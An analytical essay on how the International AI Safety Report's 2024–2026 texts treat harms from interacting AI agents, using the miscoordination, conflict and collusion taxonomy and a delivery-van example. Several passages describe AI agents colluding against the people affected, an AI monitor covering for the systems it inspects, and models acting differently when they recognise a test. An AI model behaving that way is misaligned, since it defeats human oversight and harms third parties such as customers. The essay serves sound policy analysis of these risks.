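# How the International AI Safety Report covers risks from interacting AI agents

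## The report series and the three ways interacting agents can fail

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The British government commissioned it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs it. About thirty governments, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominate experts to advise on it. Its writers published five texts between May 2024 and February 2026. Alongside subjects such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and the labour market, these texts touch on harm that comes from the way AI agents affect one another, which can occur even when no single agent is faulty. Researchers in cooperative AI, the field that studies how AI systems can cooperate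 with one another and with people, have developed terms for this kind of harm that help to classify the Report's remarks on it.

### Origin, mandate and process

The series began at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. In the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November, the governments present committed to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI, the most capable systems at the time. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), published the next day, they also agreed to support an independent international report, and the United Kingdom as host commissioned Bengio. The founding principles, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), call for up-to-date syntheses of the scientific literature. The UK government named the Intergovernmental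 Panel on Climate Change as one model. A synthesis depends on existing research, so even a serious risk will probably get little coverage if few people have studied it.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recommend no policies in the second edition of the report. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They aim to ease the dilemma by setting out what researchers know and do not know. Because they make no recommendations, a reader can judge the weight they put on a risk only from where they classify it, how much space they give it and how strong they consider the evidence.

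More than thirty people wrote the second edition, under the Chair, two lead writers and several chapter leads. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, Senior Advisers drawn from leading researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society. Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the companies that commented. The writers adopt comments where they think it appropriate and have full discretion over the content. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it.

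The panel gives technical feedback and endorses no policy, and a disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), lists a US Department of Commerce official on the panel, but the second edition does not list the United States among the nominating countries.

| Publication | Date | Occasion or subject |
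|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| First edition | 29 January 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | Capabilities and what they imply for risk |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India, February 2026 |

Key Updates are short reports published between full editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave the reason for them in the title *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. This was already a problem with the first edition. After its writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced striking test results for its o3 model, and Bengio could only add a note at the front before publication.

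The second edition covers evidence from before December 2025. It narrows the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, which the first edition covered. The main taxonomy of how interacting agents fail appeared in February 2025, about eleven weeks after the first edition was finished, which left most of a year to use it in the second.

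### Agents and systems of agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a booking system, with little human oversight. In the first edition, Bengio adds that agents can delegate, which is one way a second agent can become involved. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but concede that it is not always clear what separates an agent from a mere AI system. They use "principal" to mean the person or organisation an agent acts for.

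A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents that interact while pursuing shared or individual goals. If the agents adapt to one another, testing each one alone can miss how the group will behave. Hammond and colleagues cover only risks that could not arise in essentially the same way from a single AI system. They also argue that two agents that each do exactly what their principals want can still clash, because the principals may want incompatible things.

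If AI agents plan the routes of a city's delivery vans, one agent per van, one of them might wrongly report a bridge as closed. When the others plan around it, the mistake has passed from agent to agent, which is called error propagation. If instead all the agents run on the same underlying model, and that model misreads a new road sign, the vans will all take the same wrong turn without having influenced one another, which is called correlated failure. Hammond and colleagues discuss both under one heading, but only error propagation requires interaction, so a text can mention correlated failure without covering how agents affect one another.

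### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues are 44 researchers from universities, AI companies and non-profit organisations, a few of whom also contributed to the 2026 edition of the Report. They sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals. When people want the agents to cooperate, a failure is miscoordination if the agents have the same goal and conflict if their goals differ. When agents cooperate against people's wishes, as they might in a market, the failure is collusion. The same delivery vans on the same streets can fail in any of these three ways.

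In the first case, one company owns all the vans, and every agent's only goal is to get all the parcels delivered by evening. Two vans meet head-on in a narrow lane. One agent pulls over to its left and the other to its right, so they still block each other. They could have passed if both had pulled left or both had pulled right. This failure is called miscoordination. Because the agents share a goal, there is a best joint result to measure the shortfall against.

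Hammond and colleagues tested a similar case. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers yield to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they yield to the left. A third model, GPT-4 Vision, described road scenes to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for base models without this training. The researchers deliberately chose conflicting rules, so these results can't be used to estimate how often real vehicles would fail. The experiment does show that two agents can fail together even when each competently follows the rules it learned. The team expects such failures to become less common as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another, except where decisions take a split second or communication requires too many resources.

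Now suppose two rival firms, A and B, own the vans. Each firm's agents try to deliver that firm's parcels early, and the quick way into town crosses one bridge. A firm can spread its vans over the morning or send them all at eight o'clock. The invented figures below give the average trip time in minutes.

| | B spreads its vans | B sends all at eight |
|---|---|---|
| A spreads its vans | A 20, B 20 | A 35, B 15 |
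| A sends all at eight | A 15, B 35 | A 30, B 30 |

Whatever B does, A saves five minutes by sending everything at eight. A's trip takes 15 minutes instead of 20 if B doesn't do the same, and 30 instead of 35 if B does. The same holds for B, so both send everything at eight, and both need 30 minutes for a trip that could have taken 20. Economists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which selfish incentives conflict with the common good.

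It also counts as conflict under Hammond and colleagues' definition, which covers any outcome among agents with partly different goals that is not on the Pareto frontier. An outcome is on that frontier if no agent can do better without another doing worse. At 30 minutes each, both agents can do better, so the outcome falls short. The definition doesn't require hostility, so it covers a jammed bridge as well as a war or a depleted fishery. But it excludes some outcomes that people would ordinarily call conflict. If A rushes while B spreads its vans, B suffers badly, but this isn't conflict under the definition because no other entry in the table would help B without making A worse off.

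More capable agents do not obviously help here, because they will work out the advantage of leaving at eight more reliably. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that conflict and collusion, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as AI improves, because these failures come from the agents' goals rather than a lack of skill.

The same two firms can illustrate collusion if their agents set delivery prices as well as routes. The city's shopkeepers benefit when the firms compete. Over some months, the agents learn that if one stays out of the northern districts, the other stays out of the southern ones, and that each can charge more where it has no competitor. Shopkeepers then pay higher prices, even though nobody at either firm ordered this and the agents may never have exchanged a message.

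Definitions of collusion usually involve secrecy and often a broken law or rule. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, partly because it is hard to say whether a pricing algorithm intends anything and existing law may not cover what it does. They also include agents with a common goal that people do not share, such as an inspection agent that hides speeding by the vans it is supposed to check.

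Because of this breadth, behaviour alone does not identify collusion. Two firms might keep to separate streets to relieve the bridge, which resolves a conflict, or to divide up the customers, which is collusion, and their tracks on a map could be identical in both cases. To tell the two apart, one has to ask who is outside the arrangement and whether they lose by it.

### Risk factors, and the place of escalation

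A failure mode describes what went wrong between the agents. Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, which are mechanisms by which any of the failures can come about:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another lacks, such as where roadworks start tomorrow, and may have a reason to hide it.
- Network effects: a small change in some agents, or in the connections between them, can transform the behaviour of the whole group.
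- Selection pressures: training and commercial success can favour undesirable behaviour, so that firms keep the pushy routing agent and discard the considerate one.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can enter feedback loops or become unpredictable.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss out on mutual gains, while agents that can bind themselves firmly may use the ability for threats.
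- Emergent agency: a group can show goals or capabilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: connected agents offer attackers new methods and new targets, such as a malicious instruction that each van passes on to the next.

The factors overlap, and the team does not consider the list complete. Support for them also varies. Emergent agency is the only factor discussed without a case study, and the team calls that discussion speculative. The taxonomy was largely a forecast when it appeared. Its publisher, the Cooperative AI Foundation, acknowledged in *New Report*, a summary dated 19 February 2025, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

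Other researchers have used this framework without keeping all of its terms. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites the seven factors but lists five forms of multi-agent risk: collusion, cascading failures, information leakage, emergent harmful behaviour and coordination failures. It does not list conflict separately, and it defines collusion as agents jointly getting around safety constraints that bind each of them individually, without mentioning markets or prices. The same word may therefore refer to different things in two documents, so it is safer to rely on how each document describes the agents' behaviour.

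A conflict escalates when each agent's response makes the other's next response stronger. Escalation is not one of the three failure modes or the seven factors, but Hammond and colleagues sketch how the factors might combine to produce it: an information asymmetry starts a conflict, destabilising dynamics make it escalate, and a lack of trust prevents a settlement.

On the bridge, the contest might begin when firm A sends ten extra vans to secure its place in the queue. If each firm responds with half as many extra vans as the other just sent, the numbers run ten, five, two or three, and the contest dies out. If each responds with one and a half times as many, they run ten, fifteen, twenty-two, thirty-four, and keep growing until the bridge is full or somebody steps in. The firms' goals are the same in both cases, and only the strength of their responses differs. With fast agents, the growing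 contest may be well advanced before a dispatcher notices.

Feedback of this kind can occur without conflict. Hammond and colleagues describe how two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other in 2011 until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million, and no harm came of it. Two firms that jam the bridge at eight every morning with the same number of vans each day are in conflict by the definition above, even though the conflict isn't escalating.

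## What the 2025 Report and its Key Updates say

The first edition of the Report, published in January 2025, mentions harm from interacting agents at least once, in ten words of its executive summary. The mention does not distinguish miscoordination from conflict or collusion, and it has no citation. The two Key Updates from late 2025 both discuss AI agents but contain nothing comparable.

Besides the first edition and the First Key Update, the comparison uses the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), and the Second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

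### What counts as a direct passage

A direct passage is a sentence or table row in the main text stating that interactions between AI systems can cause harm. The main text includes executive summaries, highlights and definitions. It excludes contributor lists, and it also excludes references because a paper about multi-agent systems may be cited for a different claim.

A sentence qualifies only if it involves at least two AI systems and describes harm that comes from the effect of one on the other. Sentences about a single faulty system, many systems that fail independently, or agents working together with no mention of harm do not qualify. A sentence can qualify without using a technical term such as "collusion" or reporting any evidence.

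For the first edition, the count covers the forewords through the middle of the section on loss of control, which is about half of the text before the references. The figure is therefore a minimum, and counting the later sections on single points of failure, technical challenges and monitoring could raise it. For the interim report, the comparison covers only the forewords, the table of contents and the start of the executive summary, which is too little text for a count. For both Key Updates, the count covers the whole main text.

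| Text | Direct passages | Length | Place | In the summary or highlights? | Sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | No count | – | – | – | – |
| First edition, January 2025 | At least 1 | 10 words of a 51-word sentence | Executive summary, part on risk management | Yes | None there |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | 0 | – | – | No | – |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | 0 | – | – | No | – |

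The subject's prominence depends on where it appears as well as how often. One sentence in an executive summary probably reaches more policymakers than several deep in a chapter.

### The interim report as prehistory

The interim report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with a separate part on technical and societal "cross-cutting risk factors". No heading mentions interaction between AI systems, and the closest covers market concentration and single points of failure. The highlights at the start of the executive summary list three dangers that could emerge as AI advances: widespread disruption of employment, the use of AI for hacking or biological attacks, and a loss of human control.

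The lack of a heading on a subject is only weak evidence that a report leaves it out. No heading in the first edition names risks from interacting AI agents either, yet the text mentions them. Bengio wrote in his foreword to the interim report that this first attempt had no doubt missed some perspectives and evidence.

The first edition does not include the earlier part on cross-cutting factors among its risks. The sections on technical and societal challenges in its risk management chapter look like the successors of that part, which helps to explain why the ten words appear in that chapter's summary.

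### Ten words in the first edition

In that summary, Bengio lists three technical features that make the risks of general-purpose AI hard to manage: its unusually broad range of uses, developers' poor understanding of how their models work inside, and the growing capability of AI agents. He writes that agents may worsen some known risks and bring new difficulties. For example, users might not always know what their own agents are doing, agents might operate outside anyone's control, and attackers might hijack them. His fourth example is "the potential for AI-to-AI interactions to create complex new risks".

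This easily passes the rule, because it involves more than one AI system and the risk comes from their interaction. But it gives very little detail about what might go wrong. The phrase "complex new risks" would cover two delivery vans that block each other in a lane, two firms' agents that jam a bridge, and two pricing agents that keep prices high. A policymaker would respond to these differently, for example with a shared traffic rule in the first case and competition law in the third. The next sentence adds only that approaches for managing risks from agents are at an early stage.

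The same executive summary lists thirteen risks: four from malicious use, three from malfunctions and six systemic ones. Harm between interacting agents is not among them. Bengio instead presents AI-to-AI interactions as a complication for people who manage other risks. For many of the thirteen, he comments on the state of the evidence. He reports, for instance, that researchers have found no evidence of widespread privacy violations, and that incidents of fake content are commonly reported but reliable statistics are lacking. He makes no such comment on AI-to-AI interactions, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone had observed their risks by then or had only predicted them.

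Miscoordination would have fit naturally in the section on reliability. Bengio divides reliability problems into invented information, failures of common-sense reasoning, and failures of contextual knowledge. His examples include non-existent precedents in legal briefs and a non-existent discount for bereaved passengers. Each involves one AI system and the people relying on it. He also warns that some problems appear only in real-world use, so tests before release cannot catch them. That warning applies well to interacting agents, but his example is a system that relies on outdated information.

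The first edition defines loss of control as a scenario in which "one or more" AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. This definition allows for several systems but does not attribute the loss of control to interaction between them. The report then lists ten capabilities that could, in certain combinations, enable AI systems to undermine human control, including deceiving others, persuading people, and predicting what people believe. The list mentions other AI systems as copies that a system might make of itself or as products that it might build. It does not include secret cooperation between two existing systems, such as an inspection agent covering for the agents it inspects.

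The omission is notable because he counts on AI systems to help monitor other AI systems. He writes that some forms of AI progress could support oversight of other systems and safeguards against them. He also describes research in which AI helps people judge the work of the AI they are training. His discussion of these methods does not mention that the helper and the system it inspects could cooperate against their overseers, which would make this safeguard fail.

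The International AI Safety Report does mention systems of agents. At least five sections open with a definition of an AI agent that includes delegating to other agents. The report also describes software that lets a model hand the steps of a plan to copies of itself, and it names using several copies together as a new direction of research. All these passages present additional agents as extending what AI can do.

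### Scope as a partial explanation

The first edition sets aside risks from narrow AI, meaning AI trained for one task or a few similar ones. It also excludes military uses such as lethal autonomous weapons, because other forums deal with them. Both limits are relevant to interacting agents. Simple pricing programs, like those that drove the price of a textbook on Amazon to $24 million, are narrow software, and armed conflict is where people most readily imagine AI systems escalating against each other.

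But scope cannot be the whole explanation. Bengio says he uses evidence from narrow AI throughout the first edition. The section on bias, for example, draws on facial recognition, predictions of reoffending and healthcare tools before turning to general-purpose systems. The writers could have used pricing programs in the same way, as a warning of what more capable agents might do.

### A borderline case: models that advise each other

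One sentence in the section on cyberattacks is almost a second direct passage on interacting agents. It describes tests on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security exercises in finding hidden information or getting past a system's defences. In some tests, one AI model advised another: a copy of OpenAI's o1-preview advised a second copy, and the smaller o1-mini advised GPT-4o. These pairs performed about as well as people who had around 35 minutes for each task. Bengio comments that "this collaborative dynamic", in which models refine each other's outputs, is increasingly useful for tasks such as cyber offence.

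The sentence describes two AI systems, one of which affects the other, and the use he names is harmful. But it fails the rule because the harm comes from the purpose of the person using the tool. The advice makes the tool better at a job that person has chosen for it. According to the previous sentence, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the same level without an adviser, so an attacker could get similar help from one model.

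The opposite verdict is also defensible. If two weak models can together carry out an attack that neither could manage alone, combining them creates a danger that testing each model separately would miss. But Bengio does not make this argument, and he does not give the separate scores for o1-mini and GPT-4o that it would require.

The same reasoning excludes a nearby statement that teams of agents can work together to find previously unknown, though not very complicated, software flaws. Finding flaws also helps defenders. Google's Big Sleep system found one in SQLite, a widely used piece of software, which led to a repair. A looser rule that counted any link between cooperating models and hacking would raise the first edition's minimum from one to three or four, but all the additions would concern attackers who use several models as a better tool.

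### Competition between firms and states

The International AI Safety Report repeatedly discusses competition. It says that companies under competitive pressure may invest less in managing risks, and that governments may do the same if they see a trade-off with international competition. In the section on loss of control, the report adds that rivals may accept larger risks to stay ahead.

In this account the competitors are organisations run by people, and a single system can cause the damage. Suppose firm A hears that firm B will launch a routing agent next month, and releases its own without testing it properly. Firm A's agent then sends a van over a bridge too weak to carry it. Competition helped to cause the accident, but only one agent was involved.

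Bengio's account of "passive" loss of control comes closer to describing a risk from interacting agents. In this scenario, people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would. If two rivals did this, each system's decisions could become the other's inputs, and the two might react to each other faster than anyone could intervene. Competitive pressure would make this more likely. Bengio describes organisations losing oversight of their own systems, but doesn't discuss how those systems might interact.

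### Many users of one model

In the executive summary of the first edition, Bengio also warns about market concentration. If organisations across finance, healthcare and other critical sectors all rely on a few AI systems, a bug or vulnerability in one of them could cause simultaneous failures on a broad scale.

Correlated failure does not require interaction. If several delivery vans all misread the same new road sign, they would still take the wrong turn if each were in a different city and unable to affect the others. If the cause were instead one van's false report of a closed bridge, separating the vans would stop the mistake from spreading.

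The two problems can occur together, for example when identical agents all react to one false price and their reactions push the price further. The warning about market concentration would still fail the rule, because it attributes the failures to a shared fault and does not describe systems then affecting one another. Counting it would also obscure the fact that buying from several suppliers reduces dependence on any one model but does not ensure that the suppliers' agents work well together.

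### Contests that look like escalation

A few passages in the first edition describe something resembling escalation. In its discussion of attempts to manipulate public opinion, the report describes a continuing cycle in which AI-generated content and the methods of detecting it adapt to each other. Developers and users drive this cycle by changing their tools, so it differs from escalation between two agents that respond to each other directly while they run.

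In the 2025 Report, Bengio asks whether attackers or defenders in cyber security will gain more from AI, since both may use it. He expects attackers to gain more only under certain conditions, for example if they have access to the best systems and some defenders, such as hospitals with small security budgets, do not. In the First Key Update, he returns to the question but does not settle it. An attacker may need only one serious flaw, but usually has to take several steps to exploit it, and could be detected at each step. Both texts compare the advantages of the two sides, but neither describes an automated defence that provokes a stronger automated attack.

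Bengio briefly mentions nuclear weapons, saying some experts fear that giving AI systems authority over launches would make critical errors or a loss of control more likely. This danger could arise even if only one side had such a system. He does not mention the different and probably harder problem of two opposing systems misreading each other's moves.

A keyword search for "emergent" can also mislead, because it would group two different ideas together. Bengio uses "emergent" capabilities to mean abilities that appear in larger models but not in smaller ones, so a single model can have them. The "emergent agency" in Hammond and colleagues' list of risk factors is a property of groups.

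### The First Key Update: coordination as a capability

Agents had become a main subject by the October 2025 Key Update. Bengio reports that the best systems could complete, with 50 per cent reliability, software and reasoning tasks that take a person more than two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. In one sentence on interaction between agents, he writes that researchers had proposed methods that would let agents divide goals into sub-tasks, coordinate with several other agents and keep information in memory over longer projects.

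This sentence fails the rule because it mentions no harm, but two of the five works it cites deal with groups of agents, as their titles show. They are *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* and *AgentsNet*, which is about coordination between language models. Elsewhere Bengio cites a review of multi-agent systems for software engineering and a paper on agents that develop software by communicating with one another. So the writers knew of research on groups of agents, and used it as evidence of what AI can now do.

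The chapter on risks covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI companions, the labour market, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. Bengio selected areas where significant new evidence had appeared since late 2024, so the omission of a subject does not mean the writers considered the danger small. They may just have known of little new evidence about it.

There was little evidence from ordinary use of risks from interacting agents. Bengio describes agents being used in limited ways, such as for web searches, software development and travel planning, with uneven results. The best agents completed fewer than 40 per cent of tasks in realistic customer service simulations, 30 per cent of 175 tasks in a simulated small software firm, and 12 per cent of open-ended web tasks. Agents that often fail to finish their own work have few chances to collude in a market or start a serious conflict.

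Still, the Key Update discussed signs that models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, while stating that most of this evidence came from laboratories rather than ordinary use. There was also laboratory work on interacting agents, including the driving simulations that Hammond and colleagues had published eight months before. That evidence was thin, but mentioning it with the same caveat would have been consistent with how the Key Update treated test recognition.

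### The Second Key Update: safeguards for one system at a time

In the Second Key Update, which is about protection, Bengio and colleagues describe a layered approach in which developers train a model to behave safely, add filters when they deploy it, and monitor its use afterwards. If one layer fails, another may still prevent the harm. They list five places to monitor an AI system: its hardware, inputs, internal computations, written reasoning and outputs. A message from another agent would count as an input, so some of these tools could catch a malicious one. But a monitor that covers only one agent's traffic may miss a harmful pattern that appears only when both sides' messages are read together.

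Human approval has a similar gap. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers require users to confirm an agent's plan before it acts. In the crowded bridge example, the dispatchers at firms A and B would each see a plan to send all of their own firm's vans at eight. Each plan would look sensible for that firm, but the bridge would still jam.

The material closest to risks from interacting agents concerns identity and accountability. Agents can now make purchases, send emails and run code, and Bengio and colleagues argue that investigators need to know which system caused a harm and on whose authority it acted. They describe proposals for verifiable digital identities, identifiers that distinguish instances of the same system, and user-set permissions with auditable logs. They considered it too soon to say whether these early-stage proposals would work at scale.

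After a failure between agents, such records could show that one van's false report reached forty others, or that two pricing agents began to match each other in a particular week. But Bengio and colleagues describe the task as finding the system responsible. In a miscoordination or a social dilemma there may be no such system, because each agent did what its principal wanted. The logs would then have to help explain a pattern in which no single entry records a fault. They do not discuss this use of logs, and the passage fails the rule because the harm they mention comes from one agent.

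The company safety frameworks described in the same text also focus on individual models. At least twelve companies had published or announced one, and Bengio and colleagues find that the frameworks deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities, and autonomous behaviour. Many set capability thresholds that trigger stronger protection when a model crosses them. A danger that arises only when several models interact would not trigger this protection if each model were below the threshold.

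The counting rule leaves out bibliographies because a report can cite a paper on interacting agents without discussing them. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, a 2025 paper by Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues on the trade-off between security and collaboration in multi-agent systems. They use it to support a general statement that making AI safer can make it less useful, and that limiting certain capabilities can hinder commercial aims. Their example is a model with strong coding skills, which is valuable for ordinary programming but can be misused in cyberattacks. The main text does not mention that the paper is about agents working together.

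## What the 2026 edition says and how it classifies the risk

The second edition of the Report, from February 2026, names miscoordination, conflict and collusion between AI agents, cites research on them and has a short subsection on systems of agents. Bengio and colleagues put all of this in section 2.2.1, "Reliability challenges", under risks from malfunctions. The executive summary no longer mentions harm from interacting agents, having dropped the ten words it contained in 2025. Policymakers who read only the summary will therefore learn less about the subject than in 2025, although the discussion on page 71 is much more informative than the previous edition's.

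### Six passages in one section

Under the counting rule used for the 2025 texts, the second edition has at least six direct passages, totaling about 110 words. The count covers the forewords, the executive summary, the introduction, chapter 1 on capabilities, the opening of chapter 2 on risks, and the whole section on reliability. Later sections, such as those on systemic risks and technical safeguards, could add to the total.

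| Place in section 2.2.1 | What can go wrong | Words | Sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key information | Errors propagate and amplify | 14 | None |
| Introduction | Miscoordination, conflict, collusion | 14 | 2 |
| Table of reliability issues | Miscoordination and conflict | 22 | 1 |
| Opening of the multi-agent subsection | Coordination failure and conflict | 17 | None |
| Later in the same subsection | Errors propagate | 15 | 6 |
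| Evidence gaps | Collusion and correlated failure | 29 | 1 |

The warning in the key information that errors can "propagate and amplify through agent interactions" is the most prominent line, since many readers will read only that box. Propagation and amplification are different. A false report of a closed bridge propagates whenever other vans act on it, but it amplifies only if it grows as it spreads, for instance if a second van sees the others turning back and reports that every bridge is closed. Bengio and colleagues repeat in the subsection that errors propagate, but do not explain there how they would amplify.

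Miscoordination, conflict and collusion appear together in only one sentence, at the end of the section's introduction, without definitions. That sentence uses the phrase "undesired collusion", which is slightly odd because collusion in Hammond and colleagues' sense is already undesirable. Perhaps the adjective is meant to exclude cooperation that people want.

The table and the opening of the multi-agent subsection then omit collusion. The table has a row for "miscoordination and conflict", and the subsection opens with coordination failures or conflict. Collusion reappears only in the remarks on evidence gaps, as a concern that some researchers have raised but for which there is little empirical evidence. This may explain why it is missing from the table, which is captioned as covering documented issues, but not why it is missing from the opening of the subsection, which covers possible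 failures more generally. Bengio and colleagues give no example of collusion in section 2.2.1 and do not describe how agents might arrive at it.

The table's only example of "miscoordination and conflict" is a failure to manage shared resources because individual incentives work against collective welfare. This is a social dilemma, which counts as conflict rather than miscoordination in Hammond and colleagues' terms, so the row has no example of miscoordination.

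The subsection uses a different example, a team of agents that reviews research literature. A lead agent splits the user's question into parts and assigns each to a specialised subagent, and the subagents work in parallel. This is efficient, but a mistake by one agent can reach the others. One organisation sets up the whole team, and every agent in it serves the same user. The subsection's opening sentence mentions conflict, but its 126 words include no example of agents working for different people.

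Some other sentences nearly qualify. Bengio and colleagues warn in the subsection that agents built on the same model or using the same tools may fail in correlated ways, which can happen without any interaction. They add that "these risks may grow" as multi-agent systems become more common, and later that liability is harder to settle when several agents are involved. Neither sentence attributes a harm to one agent's effect on another, but a looser count could include both, for a total of eight.

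A less obvious case, in Chapter 1, is "model collapse". Training models on data that other models generated can cause errors to compound from one generation of models to the next. In a sense, one AI system damages another, but the rule excludes this case because the systems never act in the same environment and the harm is to the quality of the later model. In the section on biological and chemical risks, Bengio and colleagues point out that evaluations usually assess individual tools, whereas a real project might involve several AI systems, so the tests could under- or overestimate the risk. The harm in that case would come from what a person does with the tools.

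### Space compared with other risks

The table of contents of the 2026 edition allows a rough comparison of length. The page counts include figures and tables.

| Subject | Category | First page | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | 57 | 7 pages |
| Biological and chemical risks | Malicious use | 64 | 7 pages |
| Reliability, all kinds | Malfunctions | 71 | 5 pages |
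| Loss of control | Malfunctions | 76 | 8 pages |
| Interacting agents, six passages | Malfunctions, within reliability | 71 | About a third of a page |

Thin evidence can't be the only explanation for the difference. Loss of control gets the most space of any subject in the table, although Bengio and colleagues call its scenarios hypothesised and judge that current systems lack the capabilities to bring them about. They include it because some experts consider outcomes as severe as human extinction plausible. They include cyberattacks because criminals and state-associated groups already use AI in their operations. Apparently a risk can get a long section either because its harms are documented or because they could be extremely severe. Section 2.2.1 documents little harm from interacting agents and doesn't estimate how severe it could be.

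The executive summary says even less about interaction between agents. Its entry on reliability warns that because AI agents act autonomously, people have fewer chances to step in before a failure causes harm. This concerns one agent and its overseers. A separate page lists seven notable developments since the first edition, none of which involves interaction between agents.

Length is a poor measure of danger. Bengio and colleagues state that inclusion in the chapter does not imply that a risk is likely or severe, and by the same logic a short treatment does not imply that a risk is small. But length does affect how much a government can do with the text. Seven pages on cyberattacks have room for mechanisms, cases, safeguards and the problems those safeguards leave open, while a third of a page has room only to name the risks.

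### Evidence, monitoring and liability

Bengio and colleagues say that there is limited empirical evidence of multi-agent failures in deployed systems. They acknowledge earlier research on multi-agent systems in conventional software and older forms of AI, but consider it unclear how far those results apply to agents built on large language models.

The caution is reasonable for findings about behaviour, because an old pricing program and a language model may respond very differently to a rival's offer. It is less persuasive for findings about incentives, because on the crowded bridge a firm gains by leaving at eight whether a dispatcher, a simple program or a language model makes the choice. The older work can at least show where to expect problems, though not how often modern agents will run into them.

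There were also few deployed agents to study. The edition reproduces a December 2024 survey of 67 of them, most of which specialised in using computers or writing software. An agent that edits code for one company rarely interacts with agents working for anyone else. But developers were already preparing for such interactions. Bengio and colleagues mention Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, and its Agent Payments protocol. They present both as work on common standards and do not discuss what might go wrong once agents can communicate with and pay one another.

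The report's main proposal specific to multi-agent settings is monitoring. Recording how agents interact with tools and other agents would improve oversight and help people analyse incidents, and researchers are still working on how to collect this information automatically. This is straightforward for the literature-review team, because one company can record every message. If the agents belonged to two rival firms, each firm would hold half of the record and might regard it as a trade secret. Section 2.2.1 does not cover who would be allowed to combine the halves.

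The remark on liability has a similar limit. Bengio and colleagues observe that it may be hard to find out when and how a failure occurred among several agents. This concern applies to a false report about a bridge, which a specific agent sent at a specific time. But if two pricing agents have kept rates high for a year, investigators may know exactly what each did and still disagree about whether either firm should pay.

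### The argument for calling it a reliability problem

Bengio and colleagues do not defend their decision to put interacting agents under reliability, but their definitions suggest an argument for it:

1. Reliability is the extent to which an AI system functions as its developer or user intends.
2. A group of interacting agents is an AI system.
3. When its agents miscoordinate, conflict or collude, the group does not function as its developer or user intends.
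4. So miscoordination, conflict and collusion are failures of reliability.

Premise 1 can be accepted because it is the definition in section 2.2.1. Premise 2 is true of the literature-review team, which people design and use as one product. In that case premise 3 also holds, because a review full of one subagent's mistakes is not what the system was meant to give the user.

Suppose a job passes through ten agents, each of which independently makes a mistake in 2 per cent of cases, and no agent corrects another. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 per cent. If developers cut each agent's error rate to 0.5 per cent, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. Making individual agents more reliable therefore helps the group as a whole, so the section on reliability is also relevant to reducing error propagation.

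The argument fails at premise 2 when the agents belong to different owners. Firm A's vans and firm B's vans each have a developer and a user with intentions for those vans, but nobody developed or uses the combination. Premise 3 therefore has no developer or user of the group whose intentions it could refer to.

The wider category of malfunctions could include some cases in which no agent disobeyed its owner. The chapter's introduction describes malfunctions as cases in which AI systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways". That could cover a price spiral that surprises both sellers, but it doesn't cover the jam at the bridge, because anyone who has seen the table of trip times can predict it.

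### Individually reliable agents that cause harm together

The bridge example is hard to label a reliability problem because both agents do their jobs perfectly. Once B sends all its vans at eight, even a flawless agent would send all of A's vans at eight too.

A malfunction could even reduce the combined travel time. If A's agent malfunctioned and spread its vans over the morning, A's trips would take 35 minutes and B's would take 15, so the combined time would fall from 60 minutes to 50. If both agents malfunctioned in this way, it would fall to 40, and repairing them would bring back the jam.

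The remedies in section 2.2.1 don't address this kind of failure. Bengio and colleagues describe training models on difficult inputs, letting them look up facts in a database and tuning them to reason better, but none of these changes what a firm gains by leaving at eight. They also suggest that companies test agents in limited, closed-off environments before wider use. If A ran such a pilot while B still spread its vans, A's trip would take 15 minutes, the shortest time in the table. Leaving at eight would therefore look like the best choice in the pilot, even though it later fills the bridge.

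Collusion is even harder to classify. If the two delivery firms want profit, agents that divide the districts between themselves do what their users intend, so they are very reliable under the definition in premise 1. The shopkeepers lose, but their intentions are not part of the definition.

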